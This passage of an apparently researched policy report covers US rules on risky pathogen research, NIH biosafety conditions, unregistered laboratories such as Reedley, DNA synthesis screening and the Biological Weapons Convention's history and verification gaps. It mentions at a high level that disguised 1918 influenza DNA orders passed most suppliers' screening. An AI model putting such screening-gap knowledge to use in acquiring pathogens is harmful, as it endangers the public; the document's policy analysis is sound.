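| A federally funded project | Binding if the institution has NIH money for such work | No federal funding allowed |
| A privately funded project at a federally funded university | Binding on the same condition | The university must look for such work and report it every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the work |
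| A company with no federal funding | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a possible effect on later funding |

The select agent regulations continue to apply in all three rows if the pathogen is on the list.

Institutions may go further than the policy requires, because one screening system is easier to run than two. The University of Michigan asks scientists the same biosafety questions whether they seek federal or non-federal money, and some answers lead to a self-assessment for dangerous gain-of-function features. A funding condition can therefore affect privately funded research without formally binding it, but only at institutions that also want public money.

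### Objections to the July policy

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties are high and its line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research is ambiguous. The policy's wording supports the last objection. A scientist has to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, which rules out funding, from a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, which leads to review. The policy allows potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but under its definition, a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow that research.

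Supporters of tighter rules share some of these doubts. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, as saying that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

The projects already on hold give some idea of what a broad reading would catch. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the US government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it, though an experiment that makes the bacterium resist drugs would weaken the second point. A reviewer could reasonably want to see such an experiment, but it's hard to believe that some twenty tuberculosis projects are as dangerous as the bird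 flu work was. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the new system is running.

Other critics doubt the whole approach. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of ASM, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

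There is a fairly good answer to Doran. The select agent rules don't single out experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, and they don't cover unlisted pathogens at all. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against such experiments, Wain-Hobson welcomes the move away from lists because no list can anticipate everything scientists might make.

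The same flexibility makes the policy hard to apply. Gillum and colleagues had already seen this problem with the 2024 policy when they discussed it with 45 biosafety officers, scientists and other professionals at a workshop in Nevada. Participants complained that undefined words such as "reasonably" and "highly" would lead two institutions to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. One participant wanted a list of agents but worried that people would treat anything not on it as safe. Some also thought the policy's status as "just guidance" rather than law added to the confusion.

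Better guidance could settle part of this. One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. The NIH is working to the shorter deadline, which falls in mid-November 2026. Better guidance would not address the participants' other fear, that research might move to places where federal funding rules don't apply.

### A broader funding condition

The NIH is also replacing the 1976 Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, sets out a draft policy that would cover almost all laboratory research with material that could harm human health. The present Guidelines apply only when someone has used recombinant or synthetic DNA. A scientist growing ordinary tuberculosis bacteria can therefore fall outside them, and outside the select agent regulations as well. The draft would bring that scientist under a federal condition for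 the first time.

The draft would also apply to everything within its scope at an institution that receives any NIH money, including work the NIH does not fund. A table of changes from NIH (2026) lists several other differences:

- An institution would need NIH approval, renewed every four years, of a written assurance that it will comply.
- It would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures, and every confirmed or suspected laboratory infection.
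- It would have to post all its incident reports on a public website, even those too minor to send to the NIH.
- Its committee could let one member approve certain low-risk experiments, which the current rules forbid.
- Research on modified plants, and on plant pathogens that don't make people ill, would no longer be covered.

Public reporting may be the most useful of these changes, because the Texas A&M infection became public through a records request. Under the draft, anyone could read the reports without requesting them, though the university would still have to write them. Publication might also make some staff less willing to admit mistakes.

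The NIH is accepting comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version appears. The agency has asked how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, because it cannot compel them to comply.

### Laboratories nobody counted

Funding conditions and professional habits do little if nobody knows that a laboratory exists. In 2007 GAO told Congress that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had, and it repeated the finding in 2009. The government could count the BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories registered for select agents, but a private laboratory working at the same level with unlisted pathogens had no general duty to report its existence. Without a total, officials couldn't estimate how many accidents to expect or tell whether the number of laboratories was growing faster than the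 supply of trained staff.

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found people working, medical tests, freezers and nearly a thousand laboratory mice. A company called Prestige Biotech was operating there without a city business licence. Officials found containers labelled with the names of pathogens, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A House committee that investigated the site in 2023 also reported a freezer labelled "Ebola".

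The CDC inspected the warehouse in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, mostly from the labels. It reported no evidence of select agents. The House committee criticised the agency for declining to test the samples. Local officials later destroyed the samples under a court order, so nobody can be sure what the vials contained.

Several laws did apply at Reedley. The city used its building and business rules to get in. County health officials used their powers over public health hazards to take control of the material, and state law governed the medical waste. Federal law regulated the pregnancy and COVID-19 tests the business sold, and in October 2023 prosecutors charged its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with distributing misbranded medical devices and making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration. Importing infectious material would have required a federal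 permit. But no federal law required the company to register merely for keeping tuberculosis bacteria or HIV, if the vials did hold them.

On 31 January 2026 the FBI and local police searched a Las Vegas house that officials linked to Zhu. They found refrigerators and containers of unidentified liquid, and sent more than a thousand samples for analysis. The early charges against the property's manager concerned hazardous waste and firearms. As at Reedley, whether the select agent law applied depended on what was in the containers, but ordinary laws let the authorities act before they knew.

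These two sites are poor evidence about how careful most unregulated laboratories are, because a business hidden in a warehouse had little contact with the conferences, employers and grant committees through which Wedum's successors spread good practice. They are better evidence about detection. An officer happened to notice a hose at Reedley, whereas a company that wanted to do recombinant work openly in Cambridge had to approach the city first.

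A registration law would make it an offence to run a laboratory without registering, though it would not make a secretive operator register. Officials who opened the warehouse would then have had a clear basis for closing it, without having to prove a problem with its tests or its waste. The paperwork would fall mostly on honest laboratories.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants a dangerous virus may be able to build it from DNA that companies make to order, without obtaining a sample. Scientists have built poliovirus this way, in 2002, and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in work published in 2018. Many suppliers screen orders by comparing them with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and checking who is buying. A group of suppliers agreed on common standards for screening in 2009, but federal law doesn't require it.

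The government has used funding here too, through a 2024 framework that required scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen. This gave those suppliers a commercial advantage. The same executive order that ended the 2024 research policy also required officials to revise or replace this framework. Even under the framework, a buyer without a federal grant could use a supplier that doesn't screen.

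Voluntary screening has also proved easy to evade. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The cause could be poor software as much as the lack of a law, so requiring screening by law would achieve little unless someone also tested whether the screening worked.

S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee, and it has not become law.

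## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require, and how does it reach laboratories?

American statutes and grant conditions have little force in foreign laboratories, except those that take American funding. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies far more widely, with 189 member states. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. But it is a weapons treaty and contains no rules on biosafety cabinets or airflow, so a laboratory accident that infected many staff would not by itself put a country in breach.

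### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I commits each member never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

Specialists call this approach the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of conference reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes it as a ban on everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A flask of plague bacteria is therefore lawful if a university is testing a vaccine, and unlawful if an army plans to spray the bacteria over a city. Quantity can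 reveal the purpose, since vaccine research needs vials and a weapons programme may need tonnes.

Article I defines what it bans by purpose, so it already covers pathogens that nobody has discovered or made yet. American regulators, by contrast, have to amend the select agent list when a new threat appears. The drawback of the treaty's approach is that outsiders can see what materials a laboratory holds more easily than they can establish what the materials are for.

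Defensive research can be hard to classify under the convention. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. Officials called the project defensive. Critics replied that the convention's exception for protective purposes covers agents and toxins, but not weapons or delivery equipment. Both readings are arguable, because a copy built only for study may not count as "designed" for hostile use.

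Article I of the BWC does not mention the use of biological weapons. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war, and BWC members agreed in 1996 that their treaty effectively covers use too.

### The other main articles

| Article | What each member undertakes | What it can mean for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| II | To destroy existing weapons stocks or convert them to peaceful use | A former weapons laboratory may continue with peaceful work |
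| III | Not to transfer banned items to anyone, or help any state or organisation to get them | Export controls on cultures and equipment |
| IV | To take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory | Criminal law, and in some countries licensing |
| V | To consult other members about problems | Its government may have to explain what it does |
| VI | To cooperate if the UN Security Council investigates a complaint | Investigators might visit |
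| VII | To help a member that a breach has endangered, if the Security Council finds that it has | Requests for tests or expert help |
| X | To exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes | A claim to take part in international research |

The complaint procedure in Articles V and VI depends heavily on politics. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both countries denied it. The treaty's members met to consult under Article V and reached no agreement. Russia then made the first complaint ever made under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

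The accusation may have deserved to fail, but a well-founded one could fail too, because five states can veto any investigation, including an investigation of themselves. A laboratory in one of those countries, or in a close ally, therefore has little reason to expect international investigators.

### A leaky laboratory is not a breach

In the summer of 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making *Brucella* vaccine for livestock. Its waste gas carried live bacteria into the surrounding area, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive for infection. It was among the largest known escapes from any biological facility, but it did not violate the BWC. Making vaccines is a peaceful purpose, and the treaty has no article on how well a factory must clean its exhaust.

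By contrast, the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 pointed to a breach of the convention because the plant was making a weapon, which would have been a breach even if the plant's filters had worked perfectly.

The treaty's only direct safety requirement is in Article II, which obliges states to take precautions to protect people and the environment while destroying their weapons. At their five-yearly review conferences, members have since agreed on a broader reading of Article IV. The 2011 final declaration, for example, calls on them to ensure the safety and security of agents in laboratories and during transport, to prevent unauthorised access and removal. This is mainly about biosecurity, and the declaration leaves the methods to each government.

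A few viruses are subject to international containment inspections under arrangements outside the Biological Weapons Convention. The World Health Organization periodically inspects the two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, that hold the known remaining stocks of smallpox virus. These visits show that governments will sometimes let foreigners check a high-containment laboratory. But there are only two sites, their contents are public knowledge, and both governments have agreed to the visits. A treaty inspector looking for a secret programme would have none of these advantages.

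### Article IV in American law

Article IV is one of two ways international law reaches laboratories. It requires states to act but lets them choose the measures, and it sets no deadline. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before it ratified the treaty. The United States ratified in 1975 and took fifteen years to pass an equivalent law.

That equivalent was the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which the first President Bush signed in May 1990. The Act made it a federal crime to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state or organisation do so. The maximum sentence was life in prison. The Act also let the government seize agents whose type or quantity had no apparent peaceful justification.

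The Act follows Article I closely and, like the treaty, has no containment requirements. In its opening section, Congress stated that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research. A laboratory could keep anthrax in an unlocked fridge for a legitimate experiment without breaking the law. The Act was probably enough to satisfy Article IV on a narrow reading, since the article concerns weapons. On a broader reading, a state can hardly "prevent" people from acquiring weapons if it doesn't know who has the ingredients, and by that standard the United States fell short until it began registering possession in 2003.

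### Resolution 1540

The second route is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004 after it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the BWC. The states outside the treaty include Israel, which has neither signed nor joined it, and Egypt and Syria, which have signed but not ratified it, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

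UN Security Council Resolution 1540 goes further than Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention in two ways. States must pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also take "appropriate effective measures" to account for and secure related materials during production, use, storage and transport, and maintain physical protection, border controls and export controls. This is the closest general international law comes to requiring a microbiology laboratory to keep an inventory and lock its freezers.

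The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", and it named no pathogens. The resolution also deals almost entirely with biosecurity, so a state could comply by physically securing its laboratories, even if they had no containment equipment such as biological safety cabinets.

Several governments objected at the time that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else. The Council has been cautious about enforcement, perhaps partly because of those objections. A committee collects national reports, records each state's measures in a standard table, and matches states that want help with those that offer it. It doesn't inspect laboratories and cannot impose penalties itself.

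### Three national laws

Countries have met these duties in different ways. Britain used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, passed three months after the September 11 attacks. Canada passed its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009 and brought it fully into force in 2015. China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021.

| | Licence | Inspection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2001 Act | None under this Act; the occupier notifies the Home Office before keeping a listed pathogen or toxin | Police may enter to assess security, and the government can order improvements or disposal | Up to five years in prison |
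| Canada, Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Needed for most work with human pathogens in Risk Groups 2 to 4 and with listed toxins; the most sensitive also need personal security clearances | Federal inspectors check biosafety and biosecurity | Loss of the licence, fines, and up to ten years in prison for intentional release |
| China, Biosecurity Law | BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories register locally; BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories need state approval, as do experiments with highly pathogenic microbes | Health, agriculture and other authorities supervise laboratories | Stop orders, fines, and bans on working in the field; criminal liability for serious cases |

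The British Act resembles the security half of the American select agent rules. Britain covers containment separately, under workplace safety law, as in the Birmingham smallpox case. Canada's Act covers security and containment under one licence, which a laboratory needs even for organisms that are not on the American list, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.

The treaty may have had little to do with these laws. The BWC had been in force for 26 years when Britain passed its Act, and the terrorist attacks explain the timing better. Canada already regulated imports of human pathogens and extended control to domestic possession, a gap the United States had closed in 2002. China's legislature adopted its law during the COVID-19 pandemic and a year after the Lanzhou leak. The American register began before Resolution 1540, so the resolution cannot have caused it. International duties may have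 mattered more in countries that had no such law and needed a reason, a model text or foreign help to write one.

National laws are harder to count than treaty members. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have filed at least one report under Resolution 1540, but a state can report that it has no relevant law. Even a criminal ban on weapons does little to secure laboratories without rules on storage or access. In its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the BWC Working Group still asked only that states "be encouraged" to strengthen, review and update their legislation, half a century after Article IV took effect.

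### Declarations that nobody checks

Unlike other arms control treaties, the BWC has no inspectorate and no agreed way of verifying that members comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by contrast, has a staff of about 500 and routinely visits chemical plants.

Members instead make yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, which they agreed on in 1986 and last revised in 2011. A state fills in forms on its highest-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant laws, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons programmes. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* sets a deadline of 15 April for declarations covering the previous calendar year, and says a late declaration is much better than none.

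According to *BWC confidence building measures*, the declarations are not legally binding. The states that created them called them "politically binding", and some members now treat them as an obligation and others as a suggestion. Until 2021, fewer than half of members filed them in a typical year.

The submission rate has risen since then. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about three-fifths of members. By mid-August 2025, members had submitted 101 for that year.

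A declaration can still be useful, because a government may learn about its own laboratories by filling in the forms. A health ministry, for example, may have to ask the defence ministry what its laboratories do. But CBW Events notes that people who follow the treaty broadly agree that the forms lack the detail needed to judge compliance. No official body compiles or analyses the answers, and a state running a secret programme would presumably not declare it.

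VERTIC, a British non-profit that works on treaty verification, and King's College London used a method from nuclear safeguards to find out what the forms would miss. They mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring an agent to having a weapon, listed the signs each step would produce, and compared these with what the current declarations would record. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), reports that they found important gaps. This makes sense, because the forms mostly cover declared facilities and a weapons programme might use undeclared ones.

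The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva. Member states created it in 2006 with three full-time posts and added a fourth for 2023 to 2027. Four people can run a website, organise meetings and help ministries with their forms, but they are too few to visit laboratories in 189 countries and have no authority to do so.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

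Members once came fairly close to a verification system. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, including biodefence sites and maximum-containment laboratories. Inspectors from a new international organisation would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites, and could have investigated suspected breaches at undeclared ones.

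In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He gave three main reasons:

- Ordinary laboratories and weapons laboratories use much the same equipment, and a small programme is easy to hide, so visits would not catch cheats and might give false confidence.
- Inspectors could expose trade secrets at drug companies and weaknesses in American biodefence.
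- The text might undermine export controls, because states that wanted fewer restrictions on trade could use it to challenge them.

Supporters answered that no inspection system catches every cheater, but that declarations and visits would at least force a cheater to keep a false story consistent for years. To protect secrets, the text let a host cover equipment, restrict access and refuse to hand over samples on a routine visit. Chemical companies already operated under inspections required by a similar treaty. The text left decisions about particular exports to national governments.

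The American point about detection was the strongest of the three. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol offered, and they still took four years to get Iraq to admit it had made biological weapons. But they found enough discrepancies in Iraq's story to keep pressing, which is roughly what supporters hoped the protocol would do. The United States also compared the protocol with reliable verification, when the actual alternative turned out to be no verification.

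The argument about secrets is harder to assess from outside. Drug companies had an interest in protecting their production strains, but host governments could have used the same protections to hide weapons work. Some critics suspected that the United States mainly wanted to keep foreigners away from its biodefence work, and the report on the bomblet project six weeks later did not reassure them.

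The other negotiators could have continued without the United States but chose not to. That December the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The group has not met since, though its mandate has never formally ended.

Even if the protocol had been adopted, it would have done little directly for containment. Visitors would have checked whether a laboratory's declaration was accurate. They might have noticed a broken airlock, but the text contained no standard for judging it.

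### A new attempt

For the next two decades, members held annual meetings on topics such as biosafety and disease surveillance but did not negotiate new obligations. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. It gave the group 60 days of substantive meetings over four years to address seven topics, including compliance, transparency and national laws. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

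The conference had urged the working group to finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group's December session that year ended without a final report. At their annual meeting the following week, the members could not agree on a programme of work or on the rules of procedure, and the meeting, scheduled for three days, closed on the first. About a dozen delegations spoke in the dispute, according to CBW Events, and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

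The Working Group added an extra session in February 2026. Its secretariat marks each paragraph of the draft report green when members have agreed to it formally and yellow when they have agreed only in informal talks. The share of paragraphs marked green or yellow rose from about 60% to 75% during that week. By the end of the August session it had reached 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

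These percentages overstate how close the report is to completion. The hardest paragraphs come last, and members can still abandon the green ones if they do not agree on the whole report. Yellow text is even less settled. On the first day of the August session, delegations refused in the main hall to accept several passages they had already approved in private. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

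### What the draft proposes on compliance

The draft would not create a verification system. It recommends that the next review conference set up another working group to develop one. In the version of October 2025, the BWC Working Group suggested that this new body meet for 20 days a year and consider:

- mandatory declarations
- on-site and off-site methods of checking compliance
- ways to investigate an alleged breach quickly
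- a dedicated international organisation

The new group would also decide by consensus. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. If everything goes to plan, governments may be ready to decide on verification about thirty years after the protocol failed.

Members agree that the new group should exist but disagree about its task. In February the United States wanted it to focus on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X so that members could check whether rich countries were sharing technology as promised. A compromise in August borrowed wording from Article I, and members have now accepted almost all the paragraphs on what the group would discuss.

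States have still not agreed on whether the measures must be legally binding. Some argue that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others reply that a system with a binding core could also include voluntary parts. Both points are reasonable, and the draft's phrase "possible legally-binding measures" leaves the question open.

The proposals that concern laboratories directly are milder. The October draft would have states encourage private laboratories and research institutions to uphold "the highest possible biosafety and biosecurity standards", but it did not specify any standards. It also welcomed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. In August the United States proposed deleting the sentence on the guidelines, Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and China, which had first wanted to "endorse" them, said it would accept nothing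 weaker than "acknowledge". Governments that struggle to agree on how to mention voluntary guidelines are unlikely to agree on binding containment rules soon.

The draft package's two more concrete proposals would expand the Implementation Support Unit from four posts to seven and create a scientific advisory body, with an open group for all members and a smaller committee of up to 25 experts. Meyer opened the August session by pointing to recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I already bans making such a virus as a weapon, whatever tool someone uses, but diplomats still need experts to tell them what has become possible. For now they rely on events such as a briefing during the August session, where staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were due to speak, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

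### What is still in dispute

Members disagree most about trade. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire a biological weapon, so exporting countries want the final say on every sale of a fermenter or a culture. Importing countries cite Article X and complain that exporters refuse sales for political reasons. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, names transfer controls as one of the most deeply contested issues in August. Members agreed on one paragraph about these controls by repeating statements from earlier conferences.

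Some states want the annual meeting of members to be able to make decisions about the new bodies, while others want to reserve that power for the review conference held every five years. Members also disagree about whether scientists on the advisory body should have to reach consensus, and about who may contribute to a fund to help poorer countries. In August the United States opposed accepting money from donors that are not members of the treaty. This would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands warned that, in that case, it would probably not contribute either.

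CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that objected to the package in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported it. But the United States also raised objections in August. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same paragraph.

The Working Group has five negotiating days left, which UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists as 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting of members, from 14 to 16 December, is due to choose dates in 2027 for the Tenth Review Conference.

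Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he expected agreement but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie also doubts that governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether to work through the Geneva Protocol instead. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it would suit investigations of alleged attacks. But it has no counterpart to Article IV, so moving the work there would not press governments for better laboratory laws.

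## Has the ban on biological weapons held because of the treaty?

No government has openly claimed to hold biological weapons since the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975. No army is confirmed to have spread disease in war since Japan did so in China in the 1930s and 1940s. This is a good record for a treaty with no inspectors, but most states might have behaved the same way without it, and at least one secretly broke it on an enormous scale.

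### Treaty, revulsion or poor weapons?

The treaty may restrain governments because leaders fear being exposed for breaking it, lawyers tell them a project is illegal, and armies stop planning for a kind of war their country has given up.

The ban may instead have held because people found germ warfare repugnant long before 1972, in which case the treaty only put an existing taboo into law. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

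The ban may instead have held because biological weapons are poor weapons, which would mean states gave up something they hardly wanted. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a contagious disease can infect the attacker's own side.

The timing of states' decisions helps to distinguish these explanations. If the treaty restrains states, members with weapons programmes should have closed them when they joined. If revulsion restrains them, states should have refused biological weapons even when the law allowed them and generals asked for them. If states hold back because the weapons are poor, they should have lost interest once they had better weapons, with or without a treaty.

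Revulsion is a poor explanation for the record before the treaty. It may well have discouraged armies from using biological weapons, but it did not prevent Japan's attacks, which killed at least thousands of people, or stop democracies from developing the weapons. The United States, Britain, Canada and France all worked on them, as did the Soviet Union. The Geneva Protocol did not forbid this work because it covered only use, and many governments joined it while reserving a right to retaliate in kind.

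### Nixon's decision in 1969

The United States ended its offensive programme more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty can't have caused the decision. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. These reasons are partly moral and partly practical, since a weapon that nobody can control is hard to use.

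*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers compiled for the National Security Archive, also documents the politics behind the decision. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme, fuelled partly by the Vietnam War. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on a scientific panel's advice to renounce the weapons and wanted the decision widely publicised to overcome public cynicism about American policy. The day after announcing the decision, Nixon had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

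Nixon could expect credit only if voters disliked germ warfare, so revulsion probably mattered, though more through public opinion than through his own conscience.

The papers also support the idea that the weapons were of little use to the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, sent him studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and few benefits. Meselson also thought that American research would show potential enemies how to make the weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it stood to lose if poorer states acquired a cheap way to kill on a similar scale.

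The review's report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), described a modest arsenal. After 27 years of work, the military had eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles ready to deliver biological agents, and no large stock of powdered agents for use against people.

Still, some military leaders wanted the weapons. Field trials over large open areas had gone well, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for keeping an offensive capability, but Laird, the State Department and the president overruled them.

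The prospect of a treaty did play some part. An official U.S. State Department history describes Nixon's announcement as a unilateral step meant to prepare the way for a UN convention and for Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol. Britain had already proposed a draft convention, and Nixon's directive endorsed its aims. But Britain had dropped offensive work in the 1950s, relying on nuclear weapons instead. So two of the governments that did most to bring about the ban had already given up the weapons for reasons of their own.

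The CIA did not fully obey Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the agency had kept a small stockpile, which according to Wampler included 100 grams of anthrax as well as smallpox virus and botulism bacteria. The agency had worked with Fort Detrick for years on poisons for assassinations. If a president could not get his own intelligence agency to destroy its stockpile, a treaty that relied on each government's word was likely to have trouble with compliance too.

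### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and joined it in 1975, while expanding its own biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard*. He estimated that it employed about 60,000 people at its peak, including those in the military's own laboratories. According to Alibek, one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. The United States had held a little over 200 pounds of anthrax when it ended its weapons programme.

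Alibek's figures are hard to check, and a defector may have reasons to exaggerate. But American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in the 1990s found fermenters several storeys high, so the programme was certainly industrial in scale.

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted south on the wind. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, quietly kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. This evidence later showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

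The official story lasted for thirteen years. Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988, and Meselson, among others, found it plausible. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team plotted where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from the plant. Livestock had died further along the same line.

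In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. That April he had confirmed that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and ordered an end to it.

The Soviet programme fits none of the three explanations well. The treaty didn't restrain Soviet leaders, and neither did revulsion, since their scientists had prepared smallpox as a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate it. It also seems unlikely that a superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads would spend so heavily on weapons it considered useless. Historians have seen few military records, though, so the Soviet army's plans for the weapons remain unclear. The programme may have survived partly because of the many jobs it provided and because it reported to only a few officials.

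Fear of the United States was probably another motive. Wampler suggests that Soviet officials doubted the Americans had ended their own programme, and the CIA's hidden stockpile probably added to their doubts. Alibek wrote that he believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) argues that the BWC failed to detect the Soviet violation because it relied on states to report on themselves. Defectors exposed the programme instead. Inspectors would not necessarily have solved this problem. Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American teams visit its biological sites, but the teams saw civilian institutes and never the main military laboratories. The visits ended within a few years.

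### Iraq before 1991

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it, so it never accepted the full obligations that the Soviet Union broke. It built an offensive programme from the mid-1980s, and later declared that it had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and had filled some 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Some of its anthrax strains came by post, under American export licences, from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, which also sold plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris.

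The Iraqi government clearly thought these weapons worth having. Its officials later told UN inspectors that it had kept the missiles to retaliate if an enemy attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. It had also used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, so revulsion probably doesn't explain why it never fired its biological weapons. American threats of severe retaliation during the 1991 Gulf War are a better explanation, and the crude design of the warheads may have mattered too.

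Iraq wanted biological weapons and stayed out of the treaty until 1991. It ratified under pressure, after it had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had called on it to do so. If most states behaved like that, a list of members would show which states didn't want the weapons, but not whether membership makes states less likely to want them.

### Battlefields and assassinations

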